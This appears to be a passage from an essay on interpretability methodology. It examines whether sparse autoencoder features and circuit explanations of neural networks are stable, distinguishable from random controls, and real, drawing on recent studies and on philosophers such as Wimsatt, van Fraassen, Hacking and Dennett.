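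*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* lists conditions under which separate runs are likely to agree. Besides the low error and nearly perpendicular directions mentioned earlier, the data must cover the possible activations densely, and features must occur in varied combinations. If two features always appeared together, no amount of data could separate them. Most of these conditions concern the activations, so when they hold, an SAE's stability is partly evidence about the network and the text researchers ran through it.

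But stability also depends heavily on how researchers build the SAE. At the same layer of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in an SAE trained with the older penalty on total strength, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. The more stable SAE explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%. Among TopK SAEs trained on the same network, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 cut the stable share from 62% to 50%.

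Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, got a much bigger change by adding a small penalty on the SAE's own weights. In SAEs for the small model Pythia 70M, the proportion of live features shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also left most of the dictionary's features dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 still live in one case. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the improvement comes from choosing a smaller dictionary, which tends to be more stable anyway. Steering worked about twice as often with the surviving features, so the penalty may have removed mostly unhelpful ones. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung report that forcing the weights that detect each feature to line up with the direction that adds it back made runs agree better and also improved reconstruction.

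These gains in consistency aren't necessarily artificial, since a better microscope also gives more consistent pictures of the same cell. But it is hard to tell whether an SAE gives similar results across runs because the activations lead every run to one answer or because its design allows few others.

### Runs that never started apart

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and others introduced in 2025 to make features more stable between runs, are a clear example of the second possibility. They grouped a sample of activations into clusters and required every feature to be a blend of the cluster centres, with some leeway. Features that stay close to the data should vary less between runs, and the published comparisons showed much better agreement.

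Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that the clustering returned the same centres every time and that each run used them as its initial dictionary, so the runs were identical before training began. But ordinary SAEs started from unrelated random directions. Brzozowski and Chung therefore gave an ordinary SAE the same starting dictionary and compared pairs of runs on an image model and a language model. In the table, 0 means identical dictionaries.

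| SAE | Distance between runs, image model | Distance between runs, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most stable, so the archetypal restriction wasn't responsible for the improvement. In a separate experiment, Brzozowski and Chung started archetypal SAEs from different random blends of the centres. The runs began about 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart, while two ordinary SAEs with random starts ended about 0.17 apart, so the restriction slowed convergence. These tests used one set of training choices, one layer of one small language model and, for the image model, pictures of rabbits, so archetypal SAEs may do better in other settings.

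Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs start apart and move together. Only stabilization suggests that the data led the runs towards the same answer. To detect it, researchers have to track the distance between runs throughout training.

They also found a fault in the measurement. Activations often sit far from zero in one general direction, so every cluster centre points roughly that way and seems similar to the others. Before they subtracted the average activation, the language model's cluster centres had an average similarity of 0.36 with one another, and afterwards almost zero. A method that keeps its features near the average can therefore look stable without having learned anything in particular.

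SAEs can also share a starting point without researchers noticing. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably contributed to another group's reported success in matching features between neighbouring layers using those SAEs.

### Wimsatt on robustness

In a 1981 essay, the philosopher of science William Wimsatt calls a thing robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Agreement between independent methods is good evidence because they have different weaknesses and so are unlikely to produce the same error. When they agree, the most likely explanation is that they are responding to the same thing.

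Wimsatt also warned about methods that only seem independent. His example was a set of mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can act through competition between whole groups of organisms. The models' results seemed to converge on the conclusion that group selection rarely matters, but the biologist Michael Wade then showed that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made this result likely from the start.

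Reruns of an SAE use the same network, text, architecture, loss and sparsity setting. In the studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, they also saw the data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Agreement between these reruns therefore rules out errors caused by the starting weights, but not errors caused by anything the runs share.

In the earlier example of the spurious feature AB, reruns could reproduce the feature because the same loss rewards it each time. And in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, also discussed earlier, training with too low an L0 would not have settled on the correct dictionary with any new seed.

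Agreement is stronger evidence when more of the method changes. Two kinds of SAE differ little, because both reward sparsity. An SAE and a decomposition of the weights differ more, though weight decompositions are also designed to use few components at a time. The refusal direction described earlier is closer to what Wimsatt had in mind. Researchers had found it without an SAE, and the SAE trained on chat data later reconstructed it with some success. This partial agreement between two quite different methods supports the direction in a way that a hundred reruns of the same SAE couldn't.

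### What a stability requirement would exclude

Requiring only that a method give the same answer twice excludes almost nothing. A saved file of random directions meets this requirement, and so do the axes of the individual neurons. A better requirement is that runs should start far apart and end close together, which the saved file can't meet. PCA still meets it, since algorithms that compute PCA from random starts normally reach the same directions. Stability alone would therefore favour PCA over most SAEs, although PCA can't return more directions than the space has dimensions and so can't represent superposition.

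Whether a feature recurs across runs depends partly on the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, so the stable features in the trained model depend on something it learned. But the share of stable features also changes with the penalty, the sparsity setting and the similarity threshold. A pluralist can treat recurrence as evidence for a feature without treating failure to recur as proof that a feature is junk. She can also reject the claim, often made about an unstable feature, that its exact direction is one of the network's units and neighbouring directions in the same subspace are not.

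Different seeds produce many candidate decompositions, but a monist can say that they differ only in notation. On this view, the network contains one subspace or one circle, and the dictionaries are different coordinate systems for it, like maps drawn with north or south at the top. Bhalla and colleagues' proposal to treat whole shapes as the basic units fits this reply well.

The monist is right if no later part of the network distinguishes between the directions. She is also right if later layers respond only to the axes in the three-dimensional example, because the first set of directions is then correct and the second is wrong. Pluralism needs a case between these two, such as one where an attention head reads the region along one set of directions and an MLP block reads it along the other. Each set would then match something the network does, and neither would merely relabel the other.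 Counting matches between seeds can't reveal such a case. Researchers would have to intervene on the directions in both sets and check separately how the head and the MLP block respond.

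## What still gets through when the criteria are applied together?

Each of the four criteria, applied alone, admits some bad decompositions. Random directions can reconstruct activations perfectly, a spurious feature for a pair can make a dictionary sparser, and a saved file of directions never changes between runs. The natural response is to require all four at once, in the hope that each rules out what the others allow.

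A combined test can still fail in two ways. It may pass too many decompositions, leaving the pluralist with thousands of conflicting accounts of one network, or it may pass decompositions that should clearly fail, such as ones with random parts. Either problem can occur without the other, so even a test that passes only one decomposition may have passed one that should fail.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

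In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the field's usual tests in toy networks small enough to check exhaustively. The explanations were circuits and algorithms, not dictionaries of features. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that can perform the task on its own.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways. First, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network, kept those that got every answer right, and tried to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the labels fitted the activations from layer to layer. Second, they started with an algorithm for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its variables, requiring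 perfect IIA.

The network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each. In the other search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two of the 56 algorithms they list as possible for a network of this depth. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. The two searches together found about 45,700 explanations of the network's six hidden neurons.

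One neuron can have several labels. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we treat any value above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we treat only values above 1.5 as "on".

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Most of the 45,700 are incompatible in this sense, though a pluralist could accept some of the conflicts. The neuron in the example is counting, and "OR" and "AND" are both coarse descriptions of that. If a network does the same calculation twice in different neurons, two accounts that each describe one copy can both be true. The total includes both these cases and accounts that contradict each other about the steps.

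The two searches also applied different tests. A labelled circuit did not have to pass interchange interventions, so fewer explanations might remain if each had to pass every test. Sutter and colleagues' theorem gives little reassurance of that, but it relied on transforming the activations beyond recognition, whereas Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations using ordinary neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because the researchers skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

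Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The number kept falling up to four gates, after which the changes weren't statistically significant. Language models do far more tasks but are also far larger, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger in them.

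Méloux and colleagues tested one somewhat larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones and had 128 neurons in each of its first two hidden layers. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. It is still a toy network, and the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network. They acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to language models, but argue that someone would then have to show why it disappears.

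### Why not choose the sparsest?

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt the principle of keeping only the smallest circuit, since one extra neuron seems a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different account.

A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a stronger case against it. A network takes an input of 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either copy is 1. Switching off either A or B alone leaves every output correct, so three circuits reproduce the behaviour: A alone, B alone, and both together.

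Sparsity rules out the circuit with both A and B, but it doesn't favor either of the other two, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. No other preference that treats A and B alike favors one of those two circuits either.

If the network's input is 0 and we force A to 1, the output becomes 1, but a circuit consisting of B alone predicts 0. Likewise, a circuit consisting of A alone wrongly predicts 0 when we force B to 1 instead. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result, but it fails the sparsity criterion.

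Adding interventions is therefore a better way to shorten a long list of explanations. The paper proves that if some allowed explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. But in this example, the only explanation left is the whole network. If an explanation had to predict the effect of every change to every neuron, only something as complicated as the network would normally pass, and it wouldn't help anyone understand the network. A pluralist has to decide which interventions an explanation must get right, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish the rival explanations.

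### Planted features that SAEs miss

The worry about junk is easiest to test when researchers know the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions. They trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and L0. This ruled out an L0 that is too low, the mistake that corrupted features in *Sparse but Wrong*.

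In the more realistic version of the test, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. Given the frequencies in the test, the most common 9% of features account for roughly 59% of all the times a feature is active, so an SAE can score well on variance explained while missing nine features out of ten.

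TopK did much better when every feature was equally common, recovering 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as found if a learned direction had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the activations held enough information to recover the features, so missing information doesn't explain the other methods' failure. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's strict limit on active features per input leaves less room for alternatives. BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch, so it can use more features on one input and fewer on another.

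A pluralist could not defend the other three dictionaries as different but legitimate in this case, because the planted features reconstruct every activation exactly with about 20 parts, and the other dictionaries are less accurate and no sparser. But she can rule them out only because she knows the planted features. Someone who saw only the 67% and the L0 of 20 would have had no reason to be suspicious.

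### Random parts with good scores

For real language models, nobody has a list of true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with versions that they had deliberately handicapped. The handicaps affect either the weights that detect each feature or the directions that add the features back:

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change. Only the detecting weights learn.
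- The Frozen Encoder has random detecting weights that never change. Only the directions and the cut-offs for firing learn.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

All of these were trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 features, and scored in four ways, including explained variance, interpretability and probing. For interpretability, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. Probing measured how well a single feature could identify a property such as the sentiment of a review.

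The last test was causal editing. For example, the researchers replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still said that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the targeted fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

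| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88, in a single run on 200 features each. About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7.

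Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures for variance (0.79) and editing (0.73) come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, but the one for probing (0.69) comes from the Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline does that well on all three. Their own significance tests covered two kinds of SAE and three model layers (two in Gemma, one in Llama 3 8B). The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing.

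Some of the gaps are also larger than they look. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the trained SAE is 0.22 above chance and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.16. When the probe could use five features instead of one, the trained SAE reached 0.85, the Frozen Decoder 0.80 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder only 0.72.

Editing scores have a similar floor. An edit that changed nothing would average 0.5, because it would fail completely at moving Paris to Japan and succeed completely at leaving the language unchanged. At Gemma's layer 19, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama, the trained SAEs scored 0.53. So the baselines did about as well as the SAEs there mainly because editing hardly worked with any method, and only layer 12 provides a useful comparison.

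The results still count against using a fixed pass mark. A dictionary of random directions explained 57% of the variance in Gemma, and Templeton and colleagues published SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65%. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the models and settings differ, but without a baseline we can't tell whether 65% is a good result.

### How random is "near random"?

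The Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline comes closest to the trained SAE, and it is also the least random. Its directions can turn up to about 37 degrees from where they start (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which is a lot of freedom in 2,304 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that letting each direction turn by up to 37 degrees gives it almost no freedom. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true feature lying within reach of any of the 74,000 starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This is right if "reach" means pointing exactly along the feature. But a direction that starts perpendicular to the feature can turn 37 degrees towards it and end up with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The nearest of 74,000 random directions would typically start at about 0.1 and could get to about 0.68, just under the usual 0.7 threshold for a match.

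They also tried tighter limits, and the results partly support the objection. With a limit of 0.9, which lets directions turn up to 26 degrees, the editing score was 0.71. With a limit of 0.95, which lets them turn up to 18 degrees, it was 0.68. When the directions couldn't turn at all, it was 0.56 (for the same type of random start). Allowing 18 degrees of movement therefore recovers about three quarters of the difference between random directions and trained ones, which suggests that the improvement comes from the learned part of the direction.

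By contrast, letting the directions turn didn't improve the probing scores, which were 0.64 with a limit of 0.95 and 0.67 with no movement. This makes sense because a probe uses a feature's strength, which depends on the detecting weights, and those were free to learn in every version. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will track a given property by chance.

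After 5% of training, most of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE's directions had barely moved from their random starts, yet it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. A good reconstruction score may therefore be weak evidence about an SAE's directions, even when training is free to change them. But this also means that the Soft-Frozen Decoder is more like an SAE early in training than like junk, so its high scores aren't a clear case of junk passing.

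The Frozen Decoder is a clearer case because its directions are random. It scores close to a trained SAE on probing, but badly on variance and barely above the floor on editing. A pluralist who required good scores on every criterion, relative to a trained SAE, would have rejected it on layer 12.

### Beating noise and losing to subtraction

Kendiukhov (2026) ran a causal test with a different kind of control in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*. The test used AION-1, a model that takes in pictures of galaxies and maps in which survey software has marked each object's position. When Kendiukhov shifted the map by 25 pixels without changing the picture, the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically changed by 79%.

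He then looked for a direction inside the model that would undo the damage. The simplest method is to subtract the average activation with shifted maps from the average with correct maps, then add the difference back. For comparison, he trained 15 SAEs with different dictionary sizes, sparsity settings and seeds, and built a direction from the features in each that responded most to a correct map. He scaled all the directions to the same length and measured how much of the lost brightness each one restored.

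A random direction restored 13%. All 15 SAEs restored more, from 26% to 75%, so each had found something real. But the simple subtraction restored 64%, and 13 of the 15 SAEs did worse. PCA, which also takes much less compute than training an SAE, restored 68% to 73%, and only one SAE beat it.

Results varied so much between SAEs that a researcher who trained only one could have reported either success or failure. Three SAEs that differed only in their seed restored 63%, 64% and 46%. Reconstruction quality did not predict how much an SAE restored. The best reconstructor restored 54%, while the SAE that restored the most reconstructed worse than average and had only about a tenth of its features still alive.

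This is a preprint by one researcher about one model, and the control was a single random vector, which is easier to beat than a dictionary of random directions. Subtraction gives one direction made for one question, so an SAE that does worse on that question may still describe the model correctly, although an astronomer who only wants to fix the brightness estimates has no reason to use it. A pluralist can therefore reject a dictionary that doesn't beat the random vector, and use the comparison with subtraction to decide which tool to use.

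### Explanations as hypotheses

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance. They ran the study to show how easily this happens.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem and others. It cites, for example, Heap and others (2025), who found apparently interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights. This is more serious than the case of the frozen SAEs, where the language model had been trained. Stability may be better than interpretability at detecting such cases, since Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable features in their untrained GPT-2.

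The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a null hypothesis, usually that the same method would do as well on a randomized network. A researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, applies the method to each and counts how many copies score at least as high as the real network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

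With 20 copies and none scoring as high, p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

One experiment used probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the copies.

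The last experiment used activations in Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The model's representations of the words before the first layer gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction. Passing these representations through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

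The sentiment result is consistent with BERT having information about sentiment, since words like "awful" reveal a lot and even random layers pass on which words were in the review. The paper makes this point about parts of speech. A comparison with guessing shows that the information is there, but measuring what training the layers added takes a comparison with random layers.

The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar". The deeper problem, in its view, is that beating noise does not single out one explanation. It would therefore require researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. Which explanations do best is then a fact about the network. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them.

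The proposal suits a pluralist in some ways, since different purposes lead to different questions and so to different explanations. But the paper treats a tie between explanations as a sign that there isn't enough evidence to choose between them, whereas a pluralist says that several of them may be right. The proposal also can't stop people from choosing questions that favour a theory they already prefer, though it does require them to make the choice public.

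### Does a random control repair the four criteria?

Suppose a pluralist adds the rule that a decomposition must clearly beat a random control on every criterion. This excludes many poor decompositions and replaces arbitrary thresholds with a comparison. For example, she would compare the variance a decomposition explains with the variance random directions explain on the same activations with the same number of active features, instead of asking whether 65% is enough.

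The result depends on the choice of control. In layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scores 0.72 on editing, which is above the Frozen Decoder's 0.55 but slightly below the Soft-Frozen Decoder's score. A critic of SAEs could therefore choose the Soft-Frozen Decoder and a defender could choose the Frozen Decoder, which looks like the kind of arbitrary choice that a constraint is supposed to avoid.

The right control depends partly on the claim being tested, because a good control removes what the claim is about and keeps the rest. If the claim is that the network uses a feature's direction, the control should randomize the directions. If the claim is that the feature fires on a certain kind of text, the control should randomize the detecting weights. If the claim is that the network learned something in training, the control should randomize the network's own weights. By this standard, the Soft-Frozen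 Decoder is a poor control for claims about directions, because it keeps part of what it should remove.

A pluralist who uses untrained networks as a control, and rejects every feature that also appears in one, will lose some true features. For example, a feature that fires on the word "bridge" might appear in an untrained network because different words start out with different activations. The trained network still distinguishes "bridge" from other words, so the feature is correct, even though it isn't evidence of learning.

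Most of these scores are averages over a dictionary, so a dictionary can beat its control even when most of its features are bad, as in the test with planted features. Testing each feature separately would avoid the averaging, but with 74,000 features and a threshold of 0.05, about 3,700 would pass even if all of them were random. This is the same mistake that made a dead salmon appear to think. A stricter threshold would remove most of these false positives, along with some real features that are rare or weak.

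Korznikov and colleagues make the more modest recommendation that researchers developing new kinds of SAE should train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds and report the gap on each measure without combining the results into a single verdict. This is sensible, and Kendiukhov's results show why the seeds matter. But the pluralist still has to decide how large a gap is enough, and a significance test can't settle that, since it shows only that a gap probably isn't due to chance.

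Comparing circuits with a random control doesn't reduce the number of competing explanations. All 85 circuits in the XOR network get every answer right, so if one beats a control on accuracy, they all do. Further random comparisons can't separate them, though more interventions might.

The control doesn't catch subtler mistakes either. In the earlier example with arrows, the dictionary with the spurious feature AB can pass all four criteria. It would also easily beat a random dictionary, because AB does describe how A and B occur together in the data. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to look at the later neurons and see that none responds to the pair.

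## Do the constraints separate pluralism from instrumentalism?

An instrumentalist can accept every constraint discussed so far without believing anything about what a network contains. He wants accurate reconstruction because a tool that loses information is less useful, and few active features because somebody has to read them. He wants interventions to work so that he can control the model. He has good reason to avoid features that disappear when the seed changes, and to run random controls, since an SAE that does no better than noise isn't worth using. When a dictionary passes, he can adopt it, as the pluralist does, without claiming that it describes the network.

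If pluralists and instrumentalists agree about which decompositions pass, they can only differ over why these pass and what to expect next. Suppose a commuter notices that her bus always arrives just after the bakery opens, and relies on this to catch it for years. Her neighbour thinks the driver waits to buy bread, so he expects the bus to come early when the bakery is shut. Their predictions are identical until the first bank holiday. The pluralist needs a similar case for neural networks, where pluralists and instrumentalists would make different predictions.

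Researchers' assumptions give little guidance on this question. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) sorted five papers by the philosophical view they seem to assume. Three treated structure as something people impose, and none treated it as something in nature for science to discover. But this was one person's reading of five papers, none of them mainly about decomposing networks.

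### Believing only what one can observe

Philosophers of science have had this argument about atoms and electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) describes Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable. On this view, accepting a theory means believing it is right about what can be observed and committing to work with it. A chemist can use atomic theory to plan experiments and explain results, and can talk as if atoms exist, without believing in them.

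Van Fraassen takes theories literally, so he isn't an instrumentalist in the usual sense. On his view, a theory of electrons is true only if electrons exist, but doing science doesn't require anyone to believe the theory. The pluralist therefore has two opponents. The plain instrumentalist says that proposing a dictionary makes no claim about the network, while the agnostic, who follows van Fraassen, says that it does make a claim but that nobody needs to believe it.

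Van Fraassen counts something as observable only if people could see it unaided. Distant moons qualify because an astronaut could go and look at them, but a cell doesn't, because a person looking through a microscope sees only an image.

This distinction is hard to apply to a neural network. Physically, an activation is a pattern of charge in a chip, which nobody can see unaided. But a network is also a piece of arithmetic, and anyone with the weights and enough time could work out the same numbers by hand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers can measure every part of a network exactly and intervene wherever they like. But they also compare features to subatomic particles, "unseen entities" that researchers have to posit and then discover.

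Comparing directions to electrons is misleading because an electron is something beyond the tracks it leaves in a detector, whereas a direction is nothing beyond the activations. One can believe in the tracks and doubt the electron, but anyone can measure how far an activation points along a direction. The Golden Gate Bridge direction exists in Claude 3 Sonnet's activation space, but so does every other direction, so the dispute is about which directions form a pattern that matters.

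Some of van Fraassen's other doubts do apply here. He distrusts talk of natural kinds, and a feature described as one of the model's "true units" is something very like a natural kind. He is also wary of claims about what would have happened, because their truth depends on what the speaker holds fixed. For example, if we hold fixed that a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder, then there would be an explosion if Tom lit it. But if we instead hold fixed that Tom is terrified of explosions and would only light a fuse he had already disconnected, then there would be no explosion.

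A theory can be right about everything observable, in van Fraassen's sense, without being right about experiments that never take place, because his standard covers only what actually happens, whether or not anyone sees it. Pluralists usually claim more than this. When they say that removing a part would stop the model from refusing, they include prompts that nobody will ever try.

Pluralists need no mysterious metaphysics to make claims about interventions on a network that nobody performs. Once a researcher has specified exactly what to change (for example, set these numbers to zero at this layer and run the rest as usual), arithmetic determines the output, just as two long numbers have a definite product before anyone multiplies them.

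### Reality and manipulation

Ian Hacking defended realism by appealing to experimental practice. He argued that physicists should believe in electrons because they can use them to investigate other things, for instance by spraying them onto a tiny metal ball to change its charge. On his view, an experimenter can be sure that electrons exist while doubting every detailed theory of them.

Changing a model's text by turning a feature up or down isn't enough to show that the feature is real. If it were, every direction would be real. A physicist can't spray something that doesn't exist, but a researcher can add any vector to an activation and often see an effect. In Kendiukhov's galaxy model, even a random direction restored some of the lost brightness.

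Hacking's physicists did more than produce an effect, though, because they knew the electron's effects well enough to use it to study other things. The equivalent for a network would be a direction with effects predictable enough that researchers could use it to study other parts of the network, for example to find which later attention heads respond to refusals. Most directions would not be predictable enough for this.

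His separation of the thing from the theory is also useful, because a researcher can be confident that a direction changes the model's output without trusting its label. This is probably the right attitude to many SAE features, given how often Ronge and colleagues found that steering effects depended on strength and context.

### Patterns in plain view

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a kind of realism that suits networks better, because it is about patterns in undisputed data. The paper is mainly about whether beliefs exist. Some philosophers thought beliefs must be structures in the brain, and others thought they existed only in an observer's interpretation. Dennett defended a "mild realism" between these two views.

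Dennett starts with a picture of five black bars, made of 900 black and white dots. A printer then gets some of the dots wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can describe the bars briefly and list the exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, so listing the exceptions takes 90. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If the printer gets half the dots wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is no shorter than listing every dot, and the pattern is gone.

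Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Both get rich, whereas someone betting on an imaginary pattern would lose money. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own is easier to use and lets him place more bets, and that he would be broke if it were an illusion. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them is right. Jones and Brown resemble two researchers who use a small and a large dictionary for the same activations.

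Dennett's other example is even closer to a neural network. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell turns or stays off. Those rules are the whole physics, and nothing is hidden. Some arrangements of five cells, called gliders, reappear one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The cells themselves never move, but a player who thinks in gliders can predict a great deal with little effort. These predictions can fail, because stray debris can break a glider. One could also build a computer out of such shapes and have it play chess against itself. Someone who recognised it as a chess computer could work out a good move and use it to predict a later arrangement of trillions of cells.

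SAEs can easily pass Dennett's test. The GPT-2 dictionary described earlier gave a much shorter description of each activation than the raw numbers did, although it lost some information. But the dictionary with the spurious feature AB can pass too. McAllister, a philosopher of science, raised a similar objection to an earlier account of how scientists use data. Data contain many patterns, but on that account the world contains relatively few phenomena, so scientists need some way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon.

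Dennett's question about beliefs, what the pattern is a pattern *of*, helps here. AB is a real pattern in the activations, because A and B do occur together, but it is a poor pattern in what the network does with those activations. If the parts are A and B, the next step needs two links, one from A to its later neuron and one from B to its own. If AB is also a part, each neuron needs a second link, because AB has to activate both. The description of the next step is then twice as long and no more accurate. A pluralist should therefore look for patterns in how the network responds, including to interventions, and not only in the activations.

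### Reality as coherent practice

In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), Hasok Chang defends a pragmatist realism on which a thing is real to the extent that people can carry out coherent activities that rely on it. He is also a committed pluralist, and has argued that chemists gave up too early on phlogiston, the substance that supposedly escaped from burning things. By his standard, a feature is real to the extent that researchers can detect it and use it to predict and steer a network's behavior, so features from two rival dictionaries could both be real.

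An instrumentalist may suspect that Chang has just renamed usefulness. The suspicion is partly fair, but usefulness isn't always up to the user. Whether a key opens a door depends on the lock, and someone who sees that the key works because of the lock's shape already believes something about the lock. If Chang's realism amounts to this, it is more than instrumentalism. The pluralist still has to show that a feature succeeds because of the network in this way, and not because the test is too easy to pass.

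### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a much stronger realist claim. They think a trained network that generalises well contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over representations learned in training. They call this the "ur-explanation" and see the researcher's job as extracting it. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer match the network's, so matching the output isn't enough.

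They also define "representation", adapting Harding's definition. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, if the network uses this information for its task, and if a researcher can make the network mistake one thing for another by patching the pattern in. These demanding conditions rule out information that merely happens to be present.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt Hilary Putnam's argument for realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. They first argue that a network that predicts new cases well must have picked up real structure in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts what happens at every layer and survives interventions, it would be a strange coincidence if it didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

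How strange it would be for an explanation that passes the tests to be wrong depends on how often wrong explanations pass. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 candidate explanations are roughly right, that all of these pass, and that wrong ones pass 5% of the time. Then 495 wrong explanations pass, and an explanation that passes has a 17% chance of being right. If wrong ones pass 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are aware of the general base-rate problem and cite a version of Putnam's argument that avoids it. They also admit in a footnote that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak.

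The argument doesn't support its conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. At most, it shows that a successful explanation is roughly true, and two different explanations could both be roughly true. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for one small network, and success alone didn't single one out.

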